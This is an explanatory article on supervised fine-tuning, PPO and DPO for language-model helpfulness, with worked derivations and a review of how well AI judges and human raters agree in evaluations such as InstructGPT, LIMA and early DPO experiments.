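# PPO, DPO and supervised fine-tuning compared on helpfulness, and how far AI judges agree with human raters

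## What the three methods learn from, and how helpfulness is measured

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are three ways to further train a language model that can already predict text, so that its answers are more helpful. In SFT, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In PPO and DPO, it learns from comparisons in which a rater has marked the better of two answers. Developers rarely use only one method. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes recipes up to 2026 that begin with SFT and continue with some mixture of other techniques.

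Most experiments that test which method works best also rely on comparisons. Raters see two answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and pick the one they find more helpful. The raters may be people or another language model, which costs far less. Raters' errors make the methods harder to rank, because these errors are often at least as large as the difference between two methods.

### Example answers and preference pairs

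A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, as Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

The symbol π stands for the policy, which in reinforcement learning is a rule that assigns probabilities to the actions available in a given situation. Here the situation is the prompt, and Lambert treats the entire answer as a single action because in the standard set-up the reward comes once, for the finished answer.

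SFT needs prompts with answers worth copying. People wrote most of these in the early recipes, which used around 10,000 of them; strong language models now write most of them, and a recipe may use a million. The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the example answer:

SFT loss = − Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

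If an answer has two tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the loss is 0.69 + 0.11 = 0.80. The sum usually covers only the answer's tokens. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*, part of a 2026 course, that the prompt serves as context and adds nothing to the loss, so the model does not learn to write users' questions. The loss cannot distinguish a harmless synonym from a factual error if both take the same probability away from the example token, because only that token's probability enters the formula and nothing in the data marks one alternative as worse than another.

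Preference pairs supply that information. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two answers to it and a label for the answer that the rater preferred. In one of Lambert's examples, the prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The chosen answer describes how air molecules scatter short wavelengths more than long ones, while the rejected answer says only that it has something to do with light, the atmosphere and physics. A rater can choose between them in seconds without being able to write the better answer, which is much of the reason for collecting pairs. The label is only relative, though, and Lambert points out that the chosen answer may be the less bad of two wrong ones.

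The labels may come from people, language models or votes on public forums, as Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. Some developers give raters a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, and others use an eight-point scale that forces a choice. With either scale, developers commonly reduce the rating to a winner and a loser before training, which discards the strength of the preference. They also try to collect pairs on-policy, meaning that the answers come from the model being trained or a closely related model. They do this because a model learns little from a choice between two answers it would never write.

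### Turning preferences into a reward

To train a policy with PPO, developers first need a number for how good any single answer is, and a pile of pairwise choices does not contain one. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer a hidden score, the reward r, and assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

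P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Adding the same amount to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3.7 means nothing by itself. The model cannot represent circular preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, or distinguish two groups of raters with opposite tastes. Lambert calls it a useful approximation that worked in early experiments and remained in use.

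A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers typically take a language model and replace the part that predicts the next token with a layer that outputs one number, read off at the end of the answer. They run both answers of a pair through it and compute

reward model loss = − log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher, 0.69 if the two scores are equal and 1.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point lower. Training adjusts the network to lower the average loss over all the pairs. Disagreement among raters limits the gap between scores. If 73 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the loss for that pair is smallest when A scores about 1 point higher, and a larger gap would increase it. The method scales well to large datasets. Visitors to Arena, a website formerly named Chatbot Arena, vote between the answers of two anonymous models.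 Arena has fitted a reward model to millions of these votes and reports that it predicts people's preferences 8–10% more accurately than Gemini 3 and GPT-5 do as judges.

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which requires no further training of the policy. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Ivison and colleagues tested reward models this way, using answers from an SFT model. Its average benchmark result rose by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 points with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same preference data. Best-of-n sampling requires generating n answers for every prompt, which is one reason to train the policy itself to give better answers.

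### The objective that PPO and DPO share

PPO and DPO look quite different in code, but both derive from one objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the paper that introduced DPO, state it as

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, a frozen copy of the model that training started from, usually the SFT model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as the policy assigns more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model.

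The penalty is needed because the reward model's scores are only estimates. The reward model was trained on answers similar to the reference model's, and its scores become unreliable for answers that are very different. Without the penalty, the policy could settle on a few odd answers that happen to score well, and its writing would lose much of its variety.

How strong the restraint is depends on β. The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that depends on its reward:

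π_best(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Suppose that only two answers are possible, that the reference model gives the better one 10% of the time, and that the better answer's reward is 1 point higher. With β = 10, the best policy gives the better answer 11% of the time, so training has changed almost nothing. With β = 1 it does so 23% of the time, and with β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time. A small β therefore relies more heavily on the reward model being right. The result of a comparison between two methods can also depend on how well the experimenters tuned β for each.

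PPO approaches this solution by trial and error, using the reward model to score answers that the policy generates. DPO rearranges the formula so that the policy can learn directly from the preference pairs.

### Helpfulness as a win rate

None of these formulas defines helpfulness. Experiments nearly always measure it by win rate, the share of prompts on which raters prefer a model's answer to that of a stated baseline, commonly counting a tie as half a win. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that win rate is the only evaluation grounded in preference data alone. Another measure is how often a model correctly ranks the answer pairs in the dataset, but the model may rarely write such answers itself, and this measure correlates poorly with win rate. Average reward is equivalent to a win rate, after a change of scale, only if the Bradley-Terry model holds.

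*The Progress Illusion* (Xu, Gaur and colleagues, 2025) defines a win rate for a particular opponent, rater and set of prompts. In its toy example, an opponent far stronger than both models under test leaves each with a score of 0%, so the win rate cannot distinguish them. If the opponent is nearly identical to the model under test, the rater has little basis for choosing and the verdicts become close to arbitrary. The number of prompts matters as well as their content. Xu and colleagues found that more than 90% of recent work on preference optimisation used only AlpacaEval for evaluation, an automatic test with 805 prompts. With that many prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, before any mistakes by the rater.

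The rater in AlpacaEval is a model judge, a language model instructed to pick the better of two answers. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) gave five such models 4,000 comparisons on which Chatbot Arena visitors had already voted. Each judge saw the request and both answers without being told who wrote them, then wrote a short justification and a verdict of A, B or tie. It then repeated this with the answers in reverse order, because judges tend to favour one position. Han and Kim recorded a tie unless both verdicts picked the same answer. Between 12% and 22% of the results were ties, depending on the judge.

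The obvious check on such a judge is raw agreement, the share of comparisons on which it and a person give the same verdict. Ties make this number slippery. Here are ten invented comparisons:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | A | A | A | B | B | B | A | B | tie | tie |
| Judge | A | A | A | B | B | A | tie | tie | A | tie |

The judge and the person give the same verdict on 6 of 10 comparisons, so agreement with ties included is 60%. Dropping the two comparisons that the person called a tie raises agreement to 5 of 8, or 63%. Dropping every comparison that either of them called a tie raises it to 5 of 6, or 83%. Agreement rises without any improvement in the judge because the hard cases have been removed and guesses are more likely to match. Random verdicts match half the time with two options and a third of the time with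 three. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for the missing cases.

Differences in real data can be just as wide. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which used people and models to compare research ideas, two model judges gave the same verdict as people 64% and 65% of the time, and avoided directly contradicting them 90% and 93% of the time. The human raters matched one another exactly on only 44% of comparisons, but the sample was small, with a margin of error of 14 points either way. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of preferences about advertising in answers, also found that judges differ greatly in how often they call a tie, and that this alone changes how much they agree with each other.

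### Agreement on answers and agreement on models

A judge can often disagree with people on individual answers and still rank models as people would, or agree with them on most answers and rank the models differently. Suppose that people prefer model X to model Y on 600 of 1,000 prompts. A judge that reverses 30% of their verdicts at random will pick X on about 540, so X still wins by a smaller margin. A second judge reverses only 120 verdicts, all in favour of Y. It agrees with people on 88% of prompts, compared with 70% for the first judge, but it picks X on only 480 and so ranks Y higher.

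Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) argue in *JuStRank* that a judge's ability to rank models depends on how its errors are distributed across them. They had 48 judges, some of them reward models, score the answers of 63 models to 500 prompts, and compared the resulting rankings with Chatbot Arena's. The judges that did best on single answers did not always produce the best rankings. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) similarly found that the judges' relative performance changed substantially with the level at which they were tested.

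Han and Kim preregistered the prediction that errors on single answers would generally average out, but did not confirm it. Kappa between judge and voter was low throughout, from 0.05 to 0.30, partly because the sample contained no human ties, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. They compared rankings of nine models using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached 0.89, the larger Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reached only 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna, which ran with its reasoning turned off, reached 0.17. Collecting more verdicts did not correct a judge's consistent bias. Human votes clearly separated 23 pairs of models, and on eight of these Opus 5.5 did not settle on the human winner at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts per pair. Nine models make for a coarse ranking, and a single visitor's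 vote is a noisy standard, but it is hard to explain a spread from 0.17 to 0.89 by those limits alone.

Ranking very different models is also an easier test of an AI judge than comparing similar ones, which matters more here. Xu and colleagues found that the length-corrected version of AlpacaEval had a Kendall's tau of 0.87 with Chatbot Arena over all models, but only 0.20 among pairs less than 2 points apart on AlpacaEval. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since models that close together may be nearly level in the human ranking too. But papers on new training methods typically report improvements of about 2 points, and the judge is weakest on similar models, such as a PPO model and a DPO model with the same starting point.

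## InstructGPT: learning from examples against PPO, rated by people

The sequence of SFT, then a reward model, then PPO became widely known through InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the work. Earlier researchers had used human preferences mainly to teach language models single tasks, such as summarising, but OpenAI's customers made requests ranging from advertisements to career advice. The team trained models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, and had people compare the SFT and PPO versions with each other and with plain GPT-3.

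### Three datasets and about 40 labellers

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company, to write the example answers, rank the models' answers and do the main evaluation. It screened applicants on whether they agreed with its researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, and on how well they answered delicate prompts. Of the 19 contractors who later filled in a survey, three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). About 96% of the data was in English.

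The first stage was SFT on 12,725 prompts with answers written by labellers. Labellers also wrote 11,295 of the prompts and customers supplied the other 1,430, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time. The answers were short, averaging 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers'. The SFT models were trained for 16 passes over the data. Their loss on unseen examples began to worsen after the first pass, which is normally a reason to stop. Human ratings kept improving, however, so the loss was a poor guide to how much people liked the answers.

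For the second stage, labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts. Customers supplied 80% of the prompts, and SFT models wrote most of the answers. A ranking of four answers yields 6 preference pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties were removed. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single 6-billion-parameter reward model on these rankings and used it for policies of every size, because training a 175-billion-parameter reward model was sometimes unstable.

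The third stage, PPO, used 31,144 customer prompts and no further human labels, since the reward model did the scoring.

The labellers were told to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness for most tasks in the final evaluation. The win rates therefore measure something broader than helpfulness.

### A PPO update, step by step

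Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The algorithm alternates between collecting data with the current policy and using that data to make small updates to the policy. With a language model, collecting data means sampling answers to a batch of prompts.

In an invented example, the reward model gives a three-token answer a score of 1. This score applies only at the last token, but every token has its own KL penalty, β · log(π / π_ref). InstructGPT used β = 0.02.

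| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy's probability | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Reference model's probability | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0.014 | 0 |
| Reward after the penalty | 0 | −0.014 | 1 |
| Value estimate before the token | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Advantage | 0.686 | 0.586 | 0.300 |

The penalty on the second token is small, but penalties add up over an answer. If the policy doubled the probability of each of 100 tokens, the penalties would total 1.39 points, more than the whole score here.

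The value estimates come from a value model, a separate network that predicts how much reward is still to come, given the prompt and the answer so far. Without this baseline, training would make every answer with a positive score more likely, including those worse than the policy's average. A token's advantage is the sum of the rewards from that token on, minus the value model's prediction. For the second token, the rewards add up to 0.986 and the prediction was 0.40, so the advantage is 0.586.

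PPO implementations usually compute the advantage from step-by-step surprises, using a formula that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out. Without discounting of later rewards, which InstructGPT did not use, it becomes

δₜ = rₜ + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Aₜ = δₜ + λ·δₜ₊₁ + λ²·δₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward for token t after the penalty, and V(sₜ) is the value estimate before that token. The table uses λ = 1. A smaller λ gives less weight to later surprises, which reduces noise but makes the result depend more on the value model's accuracy. With λ = 0.95, the second token's advantage would be 0.571.

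The policy now has to change so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. A large change would be risky, because the advantages describe answers that the old policy wrote. PPO therefore works with the ratio ρₜ between the token's probability under the updated policy and its probability when the answer was sampled. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the objective as

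maximise E[ min( ρₜ·Aₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Aₜ ) ]

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used ε = 0.2, so the limits are 0.8 and 1.2.

Suppose an update raises the second token's probability from 0.50 to 0.55. The ratio is 1.10 and the term is 1.10 × 0.586 = 0.645, which would still grow if the probability rose further. At a probability of 0.65, the ratio is 1.30 and the unclipped product is 0.762, but the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.586 = 0.703, and the objective uses the smaller of the two. The term stops growing when the probability reaches 0.60, which removes the incentive to raise it further. If the advantage were negative, the incentive to lower the probability would stop at 0.40. Using the minimum also preserves the incentive to correct mistakes. If a token with an advantage of −0.586 has become 1.3 times as likely, the unclipped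 product of −0.762 is smaller than the clipped product of −0.703, so lowering the probability still increases the term.

Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch of answers, while the KL penalty limits its total distance from the SFT model, which could otherwise grow large over many small steps. InstructGPT's training ran for about 500 batches of 512 answers. The optimiser split each batch into eight groups and used each group once, so the ratios had little chance to move far from 1, and clipping probably mattered less than in applications that reuse each batch several times.

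PPO requires four networks: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the value model. GRPO, a later variant of PPO, drops the value model and uses the average score of several answers to the same prompt as its baseline. PPO is also sensitive to its settings. Without extra pretraining data, training of the smaller policies broke down at higher learning rates, and labellers gave poor ratings to models trained with β = 0 or β = 2. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) attributes PPO's best results to large batches, rescaled advantages and a slowly updated reference model.

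### What the labellers preferred

The test prompts came from customers whose prompts were not in the training data. Labellers liked GPT-3's answers least. Adding a few worked examples to its prompt helped, SFT helped more, and PPO did best. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at all three model sizes, and even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

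At the largest size, InstructGPT had these win rates, with 95% margins of error:

| Opponent with 175 billion parameters | InstructGPT's win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT model | 73.4% ± 2 |
| GPT-3 | 85% ± 3 |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in the prompt | 71% ± 4 |

InstructGPT beat the SFT model slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with worked examples, even though the SFT model ranked higher of the two. The margins of error are wide enough to explain this.

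Labellers who had worked on the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, which had produced no training data and taken no screening test, agreed on 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues do not say how they counted ties, which their instructions encouraged for answers of similar quality. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first, so the PPO models had not just learned the preferences of the labellers who produced their training data. Similarly, reward models predicted the choices of labellers in their training data with 72.4% accuracy and those of other labellers with 69.6%, which is close to the rate at which labellers agreed with one another.

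Random disagreement pulls a win rate towards 50%. If every comparison has a correct verdict, labellers miss it independently and at random, and there are no ties, then 72.6% agreement means that a single labeller is right about 84% of the time, and a measured win rate of 73.4% corresponds to a true one of about 85%. Real labellers also differ in taste and share blind spots, so the 85% is an illustration rather than an estimate. But careless labelling alone could hardly have produced InstructGPT's lead over the SFT model.

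Automatic grading was less reliable on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Ouyang and colleagues used specially trained models to grade the answers. With a standard question-and-answer prompt, these graders marked 25% of the largest GPT-3's answers as both true and informative, 27% of the SFT model's and 75% of the answers from PPO without pretraining updates. Human raters found a small but significant improvement over GPT-3. In their acknowledgements, Ouyang and colleagues thank two people for pointing out that the automatic scores overstated PPO's gains.

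### Losses on benchmarks, and the cost of PPO

PPO made the models worse at some tasks that GPT-3 already did well. The table gives scores for the largest models on four standard benchmarks, with worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better, and the scales differ between rows.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
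| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

SFT had already lowered three of the four scores, and PPO lowered three of them much further. The remedy was to mix ordinary text from GPT-3's pretraining data into PPO and reward the policy for predicting it well, by adding one term to the objective given in the previous section:

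γ · E[log π(pretraining text)]

Here γ is the weight on the added term, not the discount factor it usually denotes in reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues call this version PPO-ptx, and it is the one they mean by InstructGPT. Labellers liked its answers about as much as those of plain PPO. On the smallest model, strengthening the KL penalty instead of adding this term did not restore the scores, even with β at 2, a hundred times the usual value, and it sharply reduced the reward.

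At the largest size, SFT took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and PPO with pretraining updates took 60, about 12 times as much. A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Ouyang and colleagues report that the pretraining updates doubled the training time, so PPO without them may have taken about six times as much computation as SFT. Both training runs were small beside GPT-3's own, which took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. These figures don't include the labellers' pay. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the models that customers used as updated versions of those in the experiment, trained on the same human data by a slightly different method.

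### How far example answers can go

A win rate against one SFT model is weak evidence about SFT in general, because a different set of examples might have produced a much better model. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of FLAN and T0, two large collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models won only 29.8% (FLAN) and 26.8% (T0) of comparisons with the SFT model trained on labellers' answers, although that model had seen far fewer examples. Public collections consist largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification, while more than half of the customers' prompts were requests for open-ended writing or ideas.

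In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) took the emphasis on quality over quantity of examples to an extreme. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, with no preference data. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves and drew 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The prompts were varied, but the answers shared the style of a helpful assistant. The researchers hypothesized that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that further training mainly teaches it which style and format to use.

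Crowd workers compared LIMA with five other models on 300 prompts, and could declare a tie. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as DaVinci003's, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65% of cases. The figures were 58% against Google's Bard, 46% against Anthropic's Claude and 43% against GPT-4. They also preferred LIMA to a version of the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples with machine-written answers.

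These percentages count every tie in LIMA's favour, so they are higher than win rates that count a tie as half. The 58% against Bard, for example, means that LIMA lost 42% of the comparisons and may have won fewer than that. DaVinci003 and LIMA also came from different pretrained models, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of human feedback. Only Alpaca started from the same pretrained model as LIMA, and it was also trained by SFT. The experiment showed that 1,000 examples can turn a strong pretrained model into a good assistant, but Zhou and colleagues did not test whether PPO would have improved it further.

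In LIMA, "less is more" applies to the number of examples, not the amount of text. Judging by the average lengths in the two papers, LIMA's 1,000 answers contain about 685,000 tokens, while the 12,725 answers in InstructGPT's SFT data contain about 555,000. The two models divide text into tokens differently, but LIMA's answers were so much longer that it clearly did not learn from less text.

Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-4 as the judge and found largely the same trends. GPT-4 chose LIMA's answer over its own 19% of the time. To measure agreement, they gave one point when two raters matched and half a point when only one of them called a tie. Applied to the ten invented comparisons in the previous section, this rule gives 75%, between the 60% with ties and the 83% without. Crowd workers scored 82% with one another and 78% with GPT-4. With only 50 comparisons, that difference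 could easily be due to chance. The results support the claim that GPT-4 was a passable stand-in for a human rater, but they can't show that it was as good as one.

In smaller experiments with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, ChatGPT graded the answers from 1 to 6. Filtering the training answers for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point, while training on up to 16 times as many examples from the same source did not raise it. Zhou and colleagues found LIMA less robust than commercial products, and an unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer.

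### When raters mistake style for ability

If fine-tuning mostly teaches style, raters might reward a model for sounding better than it is. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that they did. The team fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which users had shared online. About 70 crowd workers compared these models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model had written which answer. They rated about 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

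The results were different on factual tests. The table shows the 13-billion-parameter model's scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

| Training | Natural Questions score |
|---|---|
| None beyond pretraining | 20 |
| General ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 |

General imitation made the model less accurate and did not improve its results on tests of coding or broad knowledge. The model did learn ChatGPT's style. Before fine-tuning, it wrote a list in 13% of the cases where ChatGPT did. After training on 150 million tokens, it did so in 81%, close to the 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, the model was asked how actor-critic methods, the family that includes PPO, improve on an older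 algorithm. It gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT had, but the content was wrong.

Crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss such errors. Gudibande and colleagues had removed the coding prompts because these raters could not check them reliably. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT. GPT-4 and the crowd workers therefore agreed while both overlooked much of the gap in ability. High agreement between a model judge and people is weak evidence of accuracy if both respond to the same surface features.

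SFT can also directly encourage false statements. When an example answer contains a fact the model did not learn in pretraining, the loss still pushes the model to produce that kind of statement, which Gudibande and colleagues warn trains it to guess. The risk is smaller when the model already has most of the knowledge, and they accept that imitation can save the cost of human-written examples if the pretrained model is strong enough.

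Later practice has followed that exception, with strong models writing most SFT answers. The million-example recipes that Lambert describes can be reconciled with LIMA, though they seem to contradict its lesson, which *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches in its original form. More examples of the same kind did little to improve LIMA's general manner of answering, while 6,000 examples of factual questions clearly improved Gudibande and colleagues' models at that one task. A developer who wants a model with many separate skills therefore has reason to collect examples of each.

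The quality of examples still matters. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, describes an experiment in which training on 9,000 conversations produced a better chatbot than training on 450,000 examples from a public collection. Chat and knowledge scores did not consistently rise together, and Türkoğlu advises engineers to check factual accuracy separately from whether an answer sounds helpful.

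### What the InstructGPT comparison cannot separate

InstructGPT, the PPO model, beat the SFT model by a wide margin, but the two differed in training data as well as algorithm. The SFT model learned from 12,725 written answers. The PPO model also learned from written answers and, through the reward model, from human rankings of answers to 33,207 prompts. These additional human judgments may account for some or all of its lead.

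The prompts also differed. Only 11% of the prompts in the SFT data came from customers, compared with 80% in the reward model's data and all of those used for PPO. The test prompts also came from customers, so PPO was trained far more on the kind of request that labellers used to judge it. The PPO policy started from a different version of the SFT model than the one it was compared with, trained on only two passes through the examples with some pretraining text mixed in. Ouyang and colleagues used the reward model to choose the final SFT model, so that model also benefited slightly from the rankings.

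One way to separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the data would be to continue SFT on the answers that labellers ranked highest. The SFT model would then learn from the same human judgments and customer prompts as PPO, but not from the rejected answers. Ouyang and colleagues mention imitating a subset of the comparison data as an option for future work, but did not evaluate such a model.

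## The first DPO experiments and their check against human raters

In the DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues made the comparison that was missing from the InstructGPT work. They took one SFT model for summarising Reddit posts and trained it further with PPO, with DPO, or with more SFT on the summaries people had preferred. The extra SFT barely helped, so imitating the preferred summaries could not explain the gains from PPO and DPO. GPT-4 did most of the judging, but people also compared some of the same summaries.

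DPO spread quickly because it was easy to run. It needs no reward model, no value model and no sampling of answers during training. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert recalls that when the DPO paper appeared in May 2023, many groups were struggling to reproduce PPO training, and most openly available assistants had received only SFT. People still needed until about that autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well.

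### From the shared objective to a loss

The derivation of DPO begins by solving exactly the objective it shares with PPO, expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model. Dividing this by −β turns the problem into

minimise E[ log( π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)) ) ]

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one, because its values do not add up to 1 over all possible answers. Their sum is the normalising term:

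Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

Dividing by Z(x) gives a proper distribution:

π_best(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The quantity to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_best) − log Z(x). Z(x) depends only on the prompt, the rewards and the reference model, so changing the policy affects only the KL term. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π_best.

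In the earlier example, the reference model gave the better of two answers 10% of the time. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 1, Z is 0.1 × 2.718 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.172, so the best policy gives the better answer 0.272 / 1.172 = 23% of the time.

For a real model, nobody can compute Z. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible answers of 20 tokens each. PPO never needs Z, and DPO removes it by algebra. Taking logarithms of the formula for the best policy and solving for the reward gives

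r(x, y) = β · log(π_best(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the example, the better answer's reward is log(0.232 / 0.1) + log 1.172 = 0.84 + 0.16 = 1, and the other answer's is −0.16 + 0.16 = 0. The best policy and the reference model therefore determine the rewards, up to a constant for each prompt.

That constant, β · log Z(x), is the same for both answers in a preference pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. What remains is a formula for the chance that a rater prefers one answer, written entirely in terms of the best policy and the reference model. DPO puts the policy under training in the place of the unknown best policy and adjusts it until the formula fits the raters' choices:

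DPO loss = − log σ( β · log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β · log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

This is the loss for training a reward model, except that β · log(π / π_ref) replaces the reward model's score. Researchers call this quantity the implicit reward. It is positive if training has made an answer more likely and negative if less likely.

### The loss for one pair

The probabilities in this example are made up and far larger than those of real answers. β is 0.5, the value Rafailov and colleagues used for summaries.

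| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's probability | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Policy's probability | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ratio | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Implicit reward | 0.5 × log 1.5 = 0.203 | 0.5 × log 0.5 = −0.347 |

The difference between the implicit rewards is 0.549. The predicted probability that a rater would prefer the chosen answer is therefore σ(0.549) = 0.63, and the loss is −log 0.63 = 0.46. Before training, when the policy and the reference model were identical, both ratios were 1, the predicted probability was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69.

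The gradient shows how each pair changes the policy:

gradient = − β · w · ( ∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected) )

w = σ( implicit reward of rejected − implicit reward of chosen )

Training moves against the gradient, which raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The weight w measures how wrong the policy's implicit rewards are for that pair. It starts at 0.5 and has fallen to 0.37 in the example. If the rejected answer's implicit reward were 2 points higher than the chosen answer's, w would be 0.88. If it were 4 points lower, w would be 0.02, and the pair would have almost no further effect. A mislabeled pair can keep a large weight because the policy's implicit rewards may continue to favor the answer labeled as rejected.

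SFT on the chosen answers uses only the part of DPO's gradient that raises their probability, without DPO's weighting. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a method that raises the probability of chosen answers and lowers that of rejected ones, again without the weighting. On summaries and dialogue it produced mostly meaningless text, probably because there was no limit on how far it could lower the probability of rejected answers.

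DPO has a milder form of this problem. Its loss depends only on the gap between the two implicit rewards, so the chosen answer's probability can fall as long as the rejected answer's falls faster. In the example, a policy that gave the chosen answer a probability of 0.01 and the rejected one 0.0067 would have the same loss of 0.46. It would have halved the chosen answer's probability, and the lost probability would have gone to answers outside the pair, which may be better or worse.

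β controls how far the probabilities must move. For the implicit rewards to differ by 1 point, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to change by a factor of 7.4 with β = 0.5, and by a factor of about 22,000 with β = 0.1. The larger factor is less extreme than it sounds, because 30 tokens that each changed by a factor of 1.4 would be enough. Lambert points out that the preference data and β fix the distance at which DPO ends up, whereas a developer running PPO can adjust the penalty as training goes on.

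### What the derivation takes for granted

The exact solution assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. A real language model has a limited number of parameters, and every update changes its answers to many prompts at once. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO can then go wrong even with unlimited preference data that follows the Bradley-Terry model perfectly.

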